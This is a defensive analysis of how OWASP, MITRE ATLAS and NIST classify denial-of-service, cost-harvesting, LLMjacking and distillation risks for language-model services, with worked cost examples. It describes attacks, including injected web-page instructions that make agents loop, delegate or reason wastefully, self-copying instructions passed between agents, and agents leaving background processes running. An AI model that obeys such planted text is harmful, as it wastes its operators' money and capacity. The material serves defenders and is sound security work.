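OpenAI's response also differed from how it would handle overload. Johnson reports that it banned accounts, tightened signup and infrastructure controls, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that let users decrypt reasoning in a different conversation. The first three measures would also help against a flood of requests, but the bug fix would not improve availability. Adding GPUs, a normal response to overload, would do nothing to prevent copying.

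Larger campaigns give OWASP's grouping more support. According to a September 2026 joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. The provider absorbs the cost of heavy use under a flat-rate subscription, so copying can also strain its resources. Even so, a billion output tokens costs only $50,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model.

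Defenders struggle mainly because each account can look normal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek and describes synchronised traffic from accounts with identical patterns and shared payment methods. A provider has to connect those accounts to see the campaign. The three US agencies add that operators switch automatically between APIs, cloud providers and resellers when one route is blocked, so a single company may see only part of the traffic.

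Controls designed to prevent model copying can work well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. This figure measures how much an outsider can learn from the model. The same defences would probably have little effect on a company's uptime or monthly bill.

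The shared vulnerability, access to inference, is real but too general to be much use, because every attack through an API depends on it. The 2023 edition's separate entry for model theft was better, as was the Cloud Security Alliance's separate category. A company that follows the current list can still count model theft separately and give it a different owner.

### Why the list has no compliance entry

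None of the three editions has an entry for breaking a law, a standard or an internal policy, which is reasonable for a list about application security. OWASP (2026) describes the latest edition as a guide to the most critical security risks facing applications that run on language models, with attack scenarios and mitigations for developers, architects and security teams. A developer can test whether a chatbot accepts oversized inputs, but testing the chatbot won't show which rules apply to the shop that runs it or whether the shop has reported a leak to the regulator.

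Misinformation has an entry even though it isn't purely a flaw in code either. A tester can at least observe false answers by using the application, and developers can add checks before another system acts on them, but there is nothing comparable to observe for many compliance duties.

OWASP deals with compliance by linking its risks to other documents. Its *Resources Library* includes a crosswalk that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in security, governance and compliance frameworks. The 2026 edition of the Top 10 has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. These links start from a vulnerability, so they help a company find the rules that apply to, say, a leak of personal data. They're less help with a duty that doesn't arise from a vulnerability, such as deleting old transcripts on time, so if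 the shop used only the Top 10, it could fix all ten weaknesses and still miss that deadline.

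## MITRE ATLAS: denial of service, cost harvesting and stolen access

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) starts from an attacker rather than from a weakness in an application, as OWASP does. Its July 2026 release has separate entries for overloading a service, running up its bill and wasting the time of the people who supervise it. None of them quite covers LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models at someone else's expense, although it is probably the best-documented way for a company to end up with an enormous AI bill.

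### Tactics, techniques and maturity labels

ATLAS describes attacks in terms of tactics and techniques. A *tactic* is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, such as getting into a system or copying data out of it. A *technique* is a method of achieving it. The 16 tactics roughly follow the order of an intrusion, from Reconnaissance (gathering information about the target) to Impact (disrupting, manipulating or destroying the target's systems and data). One technique can serve several tactics. For example, an attacker can use a stolen password to get into a system and also to gain more privileges once inside.

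MITRE divides some techniques into sub-techniques and links many techniques to *mitigations*, its word for controls. It also publishes case studies and marks each as an exercise by researchers or a real incident.

Each technique's maturity is also labeled Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. In the ordinary sense of the words, a feasible attack should work, a demonstrated one has worked in a test, and a realized one has worked for a real attacker.

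The labels reflect how much evidence there is for a technique and shouldn't be used to estimate how often it happens. MITRE labels reading a target's technical blog as only Feasible, although attackers surely read company blogs. A low label may just mean that nobody has written up a case.

### Overload, cost and wasted attention

All the techniques in this table belong to the Impact tactic:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity | Linked mitigations |
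|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) | Floods a system, or sends inputs that need a lot of useless computing | Demonstrated | Query limits, access control, input screening, resource limits, red-teaming |
| Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034) | Overloads a service to raise the victim's costs | Feasible | Query limits, access control, resource limits, red-teaming |
| Excessive Queries (AML.T0034.000) | Sends many cheap requests | Feasible | Red-teaming |
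| Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001) | Sends a few expensive requests | Feasible | Resource limits, red-teaming |
| Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Tricks an agent into doing expensive and pointless work | Feasible | Resource limits, red-teaming |
| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046) | Creates false alarms or needless approvals for people to review | Feasible | Query limits, access control |

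Red-teaming means attacking one's own system, with permission, to find its weak points.

Denial of AI Service covers inputs that require heavy computation as well as floods of requests. It therefore includes the five long requests that fit the Cloud Security Alliance's definition poorly. But it requires an attacker, so a crash caused by a bad update doesn't count.

Cost Harvesting is MITRE's closest equivalent to denial of wallet. MITRE defines it as deliberately driving a victim's AI services "beyond normal operating capacity" to increase their cost. This wording fits a company that runs its own servers and automatically rents more machines when traffic is heavy better than it fits a customer of a large provider. A visitor requesting long answers can add $9,288 a day to the shop's bill without coming near OpenAI's capacity.

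MITRE added the three sub-techniques on 30 March 2026. Excessive Queries covers attacks that send a large number of requests, while Resource-Intensive Queries covers attacks whose requests each take a lot of computing. MITRE notes that a few resource-intensive requests may be harder to detect and block than a flood of requests. Researchers have tested resource-intensive inputs on many models, but lab measurements of extra computing don't show what a deployed service would have paid.

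Agentic Resource Consumption works differently, because the attacker may never send the victim's service a request. They can plant instructions in a web page or a tool's output, and an agent that reads the text may then make needless searches, call tools repeatedly or delegate tasks to further copies of itself. Delegation is the most dangerous of these because it multiplies. Suppose each agent hands work to three others, and this happens four times in a row:

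1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agent runs

If each run uses 20,000 input tokens at GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million, the input alone costs $24.20 for all 121 runs. Stopping after two rounds of delegation leaves 13 runs, with an input cost of $2.60.

An attacker can waste analysts' time with chaff data, which is junk input that sets off a detection system's alarms so that analysts have to check them. The current entry also covers agents that need a person's approval before they act. Suppose the shop's chatbot can prepare refunds but an employee has to approve each one. A thousand bogus refund requests would cost about $30 in tokens, at three cents each. If each approval takes two minutes, the requests would also take up about 33 hours of the employee's time. A tired employee might start approving them without reading them.

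Attackers could therefore target human approval, which MITRE recommends elsewhere in ATLAS. MITRE acknowledges that approvals are burdensome and suggests matching them to the consequences of the action. The shop could let the chatbot make small refunds without approval, up to a daily total, so that the employee can focus on large ones.

### What the July 2026 release added to the controls

Two of the four mitigations for Cost Harvesting date from July 2026. The more useful one, "Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption", limits the input size, output tokens, running time and memory of a single request or agent task. For agents, it also limits retries, tool calls, depth of delegation and spending on outside services. MITRE cites OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption as a reference, but includes caps on spending and answer length, which that entry lacked.

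MITRE presents these limits as a complement to the older limits on the number of requests. It says request limits may fail against attacks that need few requests, and attackers may evade them by rotating accounts or using stolen credentials. A company needs both kinds because a cap on answer length does little against very many short questions.

The links between techniques and mitigations are less complete. MITRE links request limits to Cost Harvesting as a whole but not to its sub-technique Excessive Queries, where they would help most. The only mitigation listed for that sub-technique is red-teaming. MITRE also doesn't link its logging mitigation to any of the techniques in the table, although a company can hardly investigate an unexpected bill without records of who used what. Anyone who builds a checklist from ATLAS should read the parent entries and add logging.

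### Hurting the victim or using the victim's resources

MITRE separates cost harvesting, which aims to harm the victim financially, from *resource hijacking*, in which attackers use a victim's computing power, memory or storage for their own purposes. A competitor who makes the shop's chatbot produce endless meaningless text to run up its bill is harvesting costs, while a student who steals the shop's API key to get help with homework is hijacking resources and probably hopes the shop won't notice.

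The difference makes sense as a description of people, but it fits poorly in ATLAS, where tactics are supposed to describe goals and techniques are supposed to describe methods. Cost Harvesting and Denial of AI Service share a tactic and much of their method, since both can involve floods of requests or inputs that take a lot of computation. They differ in whether the attacker wants to cause a large bill or an outage. MITRE lists unavailability among the possible effects of cost harvesting, so the same requests could belong to either technique depending on the sender's intent.

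MITRE's own case studies show how hard these categories are to apply. In one, an attacker steals a user's login token from a desktop chat application. MITRE notes that the attacker could send spam in the victim's name, which would raise the bill on a pay-per-token plan. MITRE files the higher bill under Financial Harm, although it resembles cost harvesting, which is a separate technique. The spam could also get the victim banned, which MITRE files under Denial of AI Service even though nothing has been overloaded.

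### LLMjacking

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking and published its first report on it, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), on 6 May 2024. The attackers in the report broke into a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and found cloud account credentials there. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models for Amazon's cloud customers.

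The attackers first tested the credentials with a script that could check keys for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Azure and Google's Vertex AI. On Bedrock, the script sent a deliberately invalid request, and the type of error showed whether the account could use the model. The request produced no text, so it cost almost nothing. The attackers also checked whether the account recorded prompts and answers.

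Brucato found signs that the attackers planned to sell access. Some requests appeared to come from a program that lets many users share a pool of accounts without seeing the keys. Even with detailed logs, investigators couldn't be certain of the motive, and Brucato mentions extracting training data from the models as another possibility.

The report is best known for its estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. Brucato took the prices for Claude 2, averaged the input and output rates to get $0.016 per thousand tokens, and assumed that the attackers used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in four regions:

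500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

This is a worst case calculated from a price list and a quota, and no victim in the report received such a bill. The total also depends on the mix of tokens, ranging from $23,040 for input only to $69,120 for output only. Sysdig sells tools for detecting these attacks and benefits from alarming numbers, but anyone can check the calculation.

The potential loss has since grown. A thief who used the full GPT-6 Astra limit of OpenAI's highest usage tier, split equally between input and output, would spend $1,200 a minute, or about $1.7 million a day. That is 37.5 times Brucato's figure. Few accounts have such a high limit, and a spending cap would stop the loss much sooner. But a company that negotiates a higher quota for its own traffic also raises the amount a thief can spend.

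Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that attacks increased in the four months after the first report. It defined LLMjacking broadly as obtaining access to a language model illegally, and said that attackers usually used stolen credentials. CyberInsider, summarising Sysdig's findings, reported that requests had risen tenfold by July 2024 and that costs could exceed $100,000 a day. Most of the prompts were for role-playing, and many attacks came from countries such as Russia, where technology companies had restricted access to their models. Because these users wanted the models' answers, MITRE's term for their activity is resource hijacking.

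ATLAS includes the first Sysdig report as a case study of a real incident. MITRE breaks the incident into seven steps, from exploiting the website to the victim's losses, and classifies the last as Financial Harm. MITRE labels this technique Realized and defines it to include losses from theft or fraud, among other causes. This classification is consistent with the definition of cost harvesting. MITRE links no mitigations to Financial Harm. Of the seven steps, only the use of the stolen credentials has any, and the most relevant is to monitor how people use valid credentials.

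Brucato recommends measures that cover more of the attack: fixing known vulnerabilities, keeping credentials where intruders can't read them, and giving each account only the permissions it needs. For example, an account that never uses language models shouldn't be able to run them.

### Storm-2139

A later case involved an organised group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia in December 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* announced an amended complaint that named the four people the company considered the main developers of the group's tools. They were from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

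Microsoft alleged that the group's creators developed the tools, its providers distributed them, and its users generated the forbidden content, which included non-consensual intimate images. In The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme*, Microsoft's lawyer Steven Masada said that members had collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts with AI services, changed what the services could do and resold the access.

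Customers had left the credentials where anyone could find them, so the group didn't need to break into anything to get them. A company can search its own public code and websites for keys before someone else does.

The customers risked having to pay for the images, which were also linked to their accounts. A customer in that position might have to convince the provider, or the police, that someone else made them. ATLAS has techniques for financial, reputational and societal harm, but none for breaking a law or a contract. That is reasonable because ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and failing to meet a legal duty is something the victim does. As a result, ATLAS can be used to describe how the images were made, but not to work out what the customer has to report afterwards.

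### What a defender can see

The bill looks the same whether the person behind it is a thief or a saboteur. As with an outage, intent is therefore a poor way to sort the incident in the first hour. The route the requests took is more useful, because a company can usually find it in its logs and it determines what to do first:

| Where the usage comes from | First response | Likely place in ATLAS |
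|---|---|---|
| Visitors using the company's application | Limit answer length and spending per visitor | Excessive or Resource-Intensive Queries |
| The company's own agent, after reading outside content | Stop the task and remove the content | Agentic Resource Consumption |
| The company's key, used from unfamiliar addresses or regions | Revoke the key and find out how it leaked | Financial Harm |
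| The company's own program, stuck in a loop | Stop the program and fix the bug | None, because there is no attacker |

The third row shows that the choice of control depends on the attacker's route. Limits on the application's visitors don't affect a thief who bypasses the application with a stolen key. Revoking the key stops that thief, whether the aim is to get free role-play or to bankrupt the company.

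Stolen access can also cause an unintended outage. Brucato points out that attackers who use up the quota lock the victim out of its own models. The company would then have a financial loss and a denial of service from the same stolen key, and would want to record both.

Knowing the attacker's intent becomes more useful later. A thief who resells access wants the account to last, so may spend steadily and try to avoid setting off alarms. A saboteur has less reason to be careful. If the company believes the attacker is a thief, it should look for months of small, unexplained charges as well as the spike that exposed the theft. Intent may also matter to the police or an insurer.

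To judge intent, however, the company needs to see the prompts. Amazon's standard activity log records that someone called a model but leaves out the text, which customers can capture only by turning on a separate log. Without that log, a victim can't tell role-play from deliberate nonsense. Logging may also deter thieves. Brucato reports that the makers of the account-sharing program say it won't use Amazon keys with logging turned on.

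Sysdig published a rule that flags the invalid requests thieves use to test a stolen key, which can catch some of them before they spend much. A developer's typo can trigger the same error, so an alert is a reason to check the address and the account before revoking anything.

MITRE's distinction is better suited to planning, because a red team chooses its imaginary attacker's goal in advance and doesn't have to infer it. The team can test separately whether a saboteur could run up the bill through the chatbot and whether a thief could use a leaked key unnoticed. A company could pass one test and fail the other.

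### Whether "Feasible" is the right label

MITRE ATLAS labels Cost Harvesting and all three of its sub-techniques Feasible, although criminals have been running up other people's AI bills since at least 2024. The labels are consistent with MITRE's definitions because the thieves in Sysdig's reports wanted to use the models or sell access to them, and the victims' losses were a side effect. These incidents therefore support the Realized label on Financial Harm but provide little evidence of attacks intended to cause the loss.

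A controlled test on a realistic service should be enough to move Cost Harvesting up to Demonstrated. The testers would need the owner's permission and would have to leave the service's normal limits on. They would then compare the bill with an ordinary day's and report what the attack cost them. A company could run such a test on its own chatbot in an afternoon with a small spending cap. Agentic Resource Consumption would need its own test, because its success depends on whether the agent follows the planted instructions.

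The "Realized" label is much harder to justify because it requires evidence of motive. Billing records and logs could show that an outsider caused the cost, but investigators would also need a sign that the outsider wanted the victim to pay, such as an extortion demand or a long series of expensive answers that the sender never used. Most victims will never find such proof, and some will fix the problem without telling anyone.

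The label for Cost Harvesting will therefore probably stay too low even if such attacks become common. MITRE could avoid this by defining the technique by its effect, a bill that an outsider has deliberately or knowingly run up, and recording the motive separately. Sysdig's incidents would then count, and the label could change to Realized immediately. Until then, companies that prioritize fixes by maturity label should treat the two techniques as one risk with the higher label.

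## NIST: attacks in one document, governance in another

Like MITRE, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves legal duties out of its catalogue of attacks, but it covers them in a separate framework for managing AI risk. Both documents are voluntary for private companies. A company that uses both has to connect them itself when an incident belongs in both, such as an attack that keeps a service offline for longer than its contract allows.

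### Availability as an attacker's objective

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goal. NIST published this taxonomy in March 2025 as AI 100-2, with separate parts for generative AI and predictive AI, such as image classifiers. An attacker may want to disrupt a generative system's availability, make it produce output that serves the attacker, obtain restricted information or get around limits on its use.

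In an *availability breakdown*, the attacker tries to stop other users or processes from getting "timely and consistent access" to the system's outputs or functionality. The definition covers long delays and attacks that need only a few requests, but a higher bill alone does not qualify.

The definition also depends on the attacker's aim, which is as hard to establish here as in ATLAS. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define the same term as a disruption of access and don't mention aim, so the glossary's definition is better for a company's own records.

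The taxonomy lists three ways to attack a generative system's availability, which differ in what the attacker controls:

| What the attacker controls | Type of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data poisoning | Planted examples make the model give useless answers |
| Content the model reads, such as a web page | Indirect prompt injection | Hidden instructions send the model into a loop |
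| The attacker's own requests | Direct prompting | A request makes the model do far more computing than usual |

This is the most useful part of the taxonomy for a defender, because the choice of control depends on the attacker's route.

Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection in the most detail. In proof-of-concept attacks, researchers have planted instructions that give the model a time-consuming task before it answers. Other instructions forbid the model to use a tool, such as web search. Others corrupt the output, for example by making the model replace letters with lookalikes so that later API calls fail, or write an end-of-text marker so that the user gets an empty answer. Blocking a tool or emptying an answer takes almost no extra computing, so a company that monitors only its GPU load would miss these attacks. It should also count empty answers and failed tool calls.

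The coverage of direct prompting is much less detailed. A diagram includes "Increased Computation" under availability, but the section on direct prompting lists only misuse, privacy and integrity as examples of attackers' goals. The glossary gives a better description under *energy-latency attack*, an attack that increases delay and energy use and requires only the ability to send queries. Researchers have developed such attacks for language tasks as well as vision, but the index lists them only under predictive AI. Someone who reads only the generative half could therefore miss the attack most relevant to a chatbot's capacity. The index may change, because in June 2025 NIST added a note to the download page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, warning of an error on the page where the index begins.

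The recommended defences have a similar gap. Vassilev and colleagues suggest restricting the total number of queries a user can make to defend against direct prompting, but they don't suggest a cap on answer length, running time or spending for either direct prompting or indirect injection. MITRE's July 2026 release is more useful on this point.

NIST's attack taxonomy excludes two large groups of outages. The first is attacks on the platform underneath the model, such as a network flood, which belong to traditional cybersecurity. The second is failures without an attacker, such as those caused by a bad update or a surge in ordinary demand.

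### Legal duties under "Govern"

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) organises a company's work on AI risk into four functions. *Govern* sets policies and responsibilities, *Map* identifies the risks of a particular use, *Measure* assesses them and *Manage* deals with them. NIST's 2024 companion for generative AI has the same main title but is usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1.

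GOVERN 1.1, the first item under Govern, covers legal duties: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." It describes a condition that a company should achieve, which avoids the argument over whether non-compliance is a threat. It is also easier to assign to a named person than a threat category is, because somebody has to keep the list of requirements up to date.

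A company could meet the literal wording of GOVERN 1.1 by understanding and documenting a reporting deadline, and still miss the deadline. The profile's one suggested action under GOVERN 1.1 is firmer, and is for companies to align their development and use of generative AI with applicable laws, including those on privacy, copyright and intellectual property.

NIST is revising the 2023 framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these instructions concerns GOVERN 1.1 or availability.

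### One of twelve risks

The Generative AI Profile lists twelve risks, and availability appears in the ninth, Information Security. This category covers both hacking made easier by generative AI and attacks on the AI system itself, which could compromise its availability or expose its code, training data or weights. A phishing email written by a chatbot and an attack that takes the chatbot offline would therefore count as the same risk. NIST says that information security includes keeping the system available, but its examples cover prompt injection and data poisoning and don't mention overload.

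Compliance isn't one of the twelve risks. Data Privacy and Intellectual Property are on the list, and some content in other categories is illegal, but NIST addresses the general failure to meet a legal duty only through actions such as the one under GOVERN 1.1. NIST's definition of risk would have allowed its inclusion, because it combines how likely an event is with how serious its consequences would be, and a company can estimate both for a missed report to a regulator.

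The profile has more advice on outages than its list of risks suggests, but much of it is hard to find. GOVERN 6.2 deals with contingency plans for failures at suppliers, and NIST tags each suggested action with the risks it addresses:

| Suggested action | Risks NIST links to it |
|---|---|
| Set policies for redundancy, including copies of model weights | Harmful Bias and Homogenization |
| Test fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand | Information Integrity |
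| Rehearse plans for incidents at suppliers, and check them against breach-reporting laws | Information Security and four others |
| Negotiate incident and support terms with vendors | Information Security and two others |

A reader who filters the actions by Information Security, the category that contains availability, would miss redundancy and fallbacks, two of the most useful measures for an organization whose model supplier goes offline. Reading all of GOVERN 6.2, regardless of tags, is better.

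The table also shows that NIST's separation is incomplete. Govern includes both preparations for an outage and checks against reporting laws, and one action combines them. But GOVERN 6.2 concerns suppliers, so a company that runs its own model has to apply the advice to itself.

Some of the profile's gaps may exist because the working group behind it concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before release and incident disclosure. Keeping a busy service running was not one of its main subjects.

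### The controls, and the drafts that adapt them to AI

NIST's detailed measures against outages are in SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies have to use and other organisations can adopt. These controls are the most relevant:

| Control | What it asks for | How the shop could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| SC-5, Denial-of-Service Protection | Name the types of event to guard against and choose measures for each | Include a few very long requests as a type |
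| SC-6, Resource Availability | Allocate resources by priority or quota | Cap the tokens each visitor can have in progress |
| CP-2, Contingency Plan | Identify essential functions, recovery goals and who does what | Decide how long the chatbot can be down before staff take over |
| CP-7, Alternate Processing Site | Arrange another place to run the system | Prepare a second location or provider |
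| CP-10, System Recovery and Reconstitution | Restore the system to a known state after a failure | Practise rolling back an update |

SC-5 is broader than the definition in AI 100-2. NIST's explanation of the control lists poor capacity planning as a cause of denial of service, so SC-5 would cover DeepSeek's shortage after the R1 launch as well as attacks.

SC-6 is well suited to language models because some users take up much more GPU memory than others. NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all include SC-5, but none includes SC-6. A company that adopted only a standard set could therefore have protection against flooding attacks but no quota on tokens.

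An *overlay* can fix this kind of gap by adapting the catalogue to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* describes a project to write overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI development. The overlays will protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. They will also draw on AI 100-2, so they should connect the attacks NIST describes there to its controls. They aren't designed to cover compliance in general.

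As of 20 October 2026, the project's page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, and NIST (2026) plans to include the outline's content in two reports, NISTIR 8605 and 8605A. A company with a chatbot therefore has the general catalogue and a description of the planned overlay, but not yet a list of controls chosen for chatbots. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October, when it changed the name to follow an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so a search for the project needs both names.

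The Cyber AI Profile is a separate project that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and planned to follow it with an initial public draft. The preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST accepted comments on it until 30 January 2026. Participants at a workshop that month raised governance challenges, among other themes, and NIST intended to use the discussion to inform the next draft.

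This profile could do the most to bring the two risks together. Organisations using the Cybersecurity Framework are already expected to maintain enough capacity and to manage their legal, regulatory and contractual requirements. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, reports that NIST expects companies to use the profile alongside the AI Risk Management Framework, and suggests that regulators may treat it as a benchmark even though it is voluntary.

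### An outage that breaks a contract

Suppose the shop now runs its chatbot on its own GPUs and sells the service to other retailers. It promises them 99.9% availability each month, which in a 30-day month allows:

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes of downtime

An attacker fills the GPUs' memory with long requests, and nobody else can use the chatbot for three hours. Availability for the month falls to 99.58% at best, so the shop owes the retailers a refund. Suppose also that a law requires the shop to report an outage this serious within 72 hours.

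| What the shop needs to know | Where NIST covers it | What the shop has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker did | AI 100-2, availability breakdown | Evidence that there was an attacker |
| How to limit the next one | SP 800-53, SC-5 and SC-6 | The quota for each visitor |
| Whether to tell a regulator | GOVERN 1.1, and SP 800-53's control on incident reporting, IR-6 | The law, the regulator and the deadline |
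| Whether it broke its contract | No direct equivalent in the AI documents | The 43-minute limit and the refund |

The profile is weakest on contracts. GOVERN 1.1 refers to legal and regulatory requirements, and a binding contract arguably creates a legal requirement. But the profile's advice on service agreements is mostly for buyers. It recommends that they ask vendors for terms on incident response, response times and "availability of critical support", which seems to refer to support staff rather than model uptime. For sellers, the profile recommends having terms of service but doesn't mention uptime.

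If a faulty update had caused the same three hours of downtime, AI 100-2 would not apply. The shop would still owe the refund and, if the law covers accidents, would still have to file the report. It would also still need SC-5 and SC-6, because a quota limits the damage from a runaway program as well as from an attack.

A good argument for keeping the attack taxonomy separate is that researchers who study availability breakdowns need to know they are comparing attacks. Adding missed refunds and late reports would make their category less useful. The separation creates extra work for companies, but not much if they prepare. The shop could put the uptime limit, the reporting deadline and the names of the people responsible in its contingency plan, where the engineer on call will see them. The engineer could then alert the lawyers after 43 minutes of downtime, without waiting to find out whether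 anyone had attacked the service.

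## Expensive prompts, and what they do to other users

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov et al., 2020) describes inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. NIST now calls attacks that use such inputs energy-latency attacks. The paper reports that these inputs raised the energy use of established vision and language models by a factor of 10 to 200.

Language models gave attackers more opportunities, because two equally short prompts can produce answers of 50 tokens or 50,000. Researchers have found many ways to get the longer answer, and they usually call the result denial of service. But a long answer mainly costs whoever pays for the tokens. It denies service only if other users have to wait, and many studies don't measure whether they do.

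### Overthinking and unbounded drift

In their March 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues sort these attacks by the model's behavior, specifically whether the extra text still serves the user's task and whether the model is still on course to stop normally.

In *overthinking*, the answer stays on the subject and ends by itself but is far longer than it needs to be. For example, a reasoning model asked to add 2 and 3 may write a long, repetitive chain of reasoning before it answers. In *unbounded drift*, the task or the normal stopping process no longer controls the text. An attack called LoopLLM causes this by pushing a model into repeating itself. A model that has repeated a passage becomes more likely to repeat it again, so such loops tend to continue. "Unbounded" refers to this tendency, but the provider's length limit still ends the answer.

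Length alone doesn't separate drifting from overthinking. A model that repeats the same sentence for 2,000 tokens is drifting, while one that spends 20,000 tokens on overcautious arithmetic is overthinking. If an answer starts as one and turns into the other, Zhang and colleagues classify it by what mainly prolongs it. The distinction helps defenders because software can look for the visible pattern in a loop, whereas overthinking looks like careful work.

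The two criteria can also conflict. Some attacks make a model solve an irrelevant puzzle before it answers, so the extra text is off task but ends normally. Zhang and colleagues classify at least one of these attacks as overthinking, which suggests that they give more weight to whether the text ends normally than to whether it stays on task. A company could avoid the problem by recording the result for each criterion separately.

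### Reasoning models, images and agents

Reasoning models are an obvious target because they generate hidden intermediate steps. *Inducing Overthink*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes an automated attack that exploits their tendency to reason at length about incomplete or contradictory inputs. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals. A customer could perhaps trigger the same behaviour by accident, for example by writing that a parcel both arrived and never arrived.

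Models that accept images can receive expensive prompts through a camera. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text in a robot's surroundings that makes its vision-language model reason for longer. To do this reliably, the text has to make the situation seem to need more thought. The delay may matter more than the bill, because a robot has to act in time. Zhang and colleagues also describe LingoLoop, an attack in which a model gets stuck describing a picture.

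Agents can waste computing resources in ways that a single answer can't. In LeechHijack, one of the attacks in the survey, the attacker adds their own job to the agent's work while its output still looks normal. MITRE would probably call this resource hijacking, since the attacker benefits from the work. CORBA, another attack, spreads instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. The survey also describes agents that operate a computer and start background processes with nothing to stop them. Those processes can keep using the server after the agent has finished writing, so a company that counts only tokens would miss them.

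### Costly material in a page the model reads

NIST identifies three routes for an attack on availability: content the model reads, the attacker's own requests, and the model's training. For each route, a recent study has measured the effects.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied the first route in *OverThink*. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page, a document or a code repository. When someone later asks an application an ordinary question, the application retrieves that source and passes it to a reasoning model. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the question correctly, so the user has no reason to complain, though the answer may arrive a little late.

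Models can use more reasoning tokens on problems that people find easier. Across three models, Sudoku puzzles took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models use the most tokens on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because each check is a chance to go back and try again. A filter for advanced mathematics would therefore miss some of the prompts that use the most tokens.

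The main tests used nine models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and versions of Claude and Gemini, with 100 questions from each of two factual datasets and 150 from a set of multi-step reasoning problems. The abstract gives these increases in reasoning tokens:

| Material | Increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| FreshQA, factual questions | 13 times |
| SQuAD, factual questions | 46 times |
| MuSR, multi-step reasoning | 12 times |
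| Images | Up to 2.7 times |
| Coding agents | Up to 17 times |

These multipliers are less precise than they look. The introduction gives a maximum of 12.7 times for coding agents instead of 17, and GPT-5 alone reached 27.7 times on FreshQA. The image test had only fifteen altered samples. In one extreme case, a coding agent asked for a blackjack game went from 215 reasoning tokens to 9,693, or 45 times as many.

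A multiplier also depends on how little the model reasoned before the attack, so the number of extra tokens is more useful for estimating a bill. In one example, a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 tokens to work out that nobody has, and with the puzzle in its reading material it used 10,624. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, the cost would rise from 2 cents to 53 cents. If the shop's chatbot read a page like that for 1,000 visitors a day, the extra cost would be:

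10,240 × 1,000 × $0.00005 = $512 a day

A spending limit for each visitor would reduce the bill, but it would cut off those visitors even though they had done nothing wrong. Kumar and colleagues point out that with a limit on output tokens, a model may use up its allowance before it finishes, so that the customer pays for an incomplete or empty answer.

The experiments don't show how often an attack would reach a real user. Kumar and colleagues inserted the puzzles into text that the model was certain to receive, whereas a real attacker has to get a page into the search results or a file into the right repository. They also avoided pages that change often, to keep the tests repeatable. The multipliers describe the resources one request uses, so a provider can't tell from them whether the next person in the queue has to wait.

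### Short requests with very long answers

An attacker who sends requests directly doesn't need to plant anything. But most methods for finding expensive requests require access to the model's internals, which commercial providers keep secret. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the length of each answer. An automated search tries short inputs and uses the ones that produce longer answers to choose the next inputs.

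Li and colleagues tested eight models from companies including Google, OpenAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta. The inputs were 20 tokens long, and an attack counted as successful if the answer passed 4,000 tokens, close to the test's limit of 4,096. The search for a successful input took about 10,000 tokens in total for four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and up to 100,000 for the others. The searches that Li and colleagues priced cost between 2 and 44 cents.

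The test can't show whether an answer that reached the 4,096-token limit would have ended a sentence later or gone on forever. It therefore can't support the "infinite thinking" in the paper's subtitle. At GPT-6 Astra's price, an answer of that length costs 20 cents, which is eight times the cost of the shop's usual 500-token answer but far below the $6.40 maximum.

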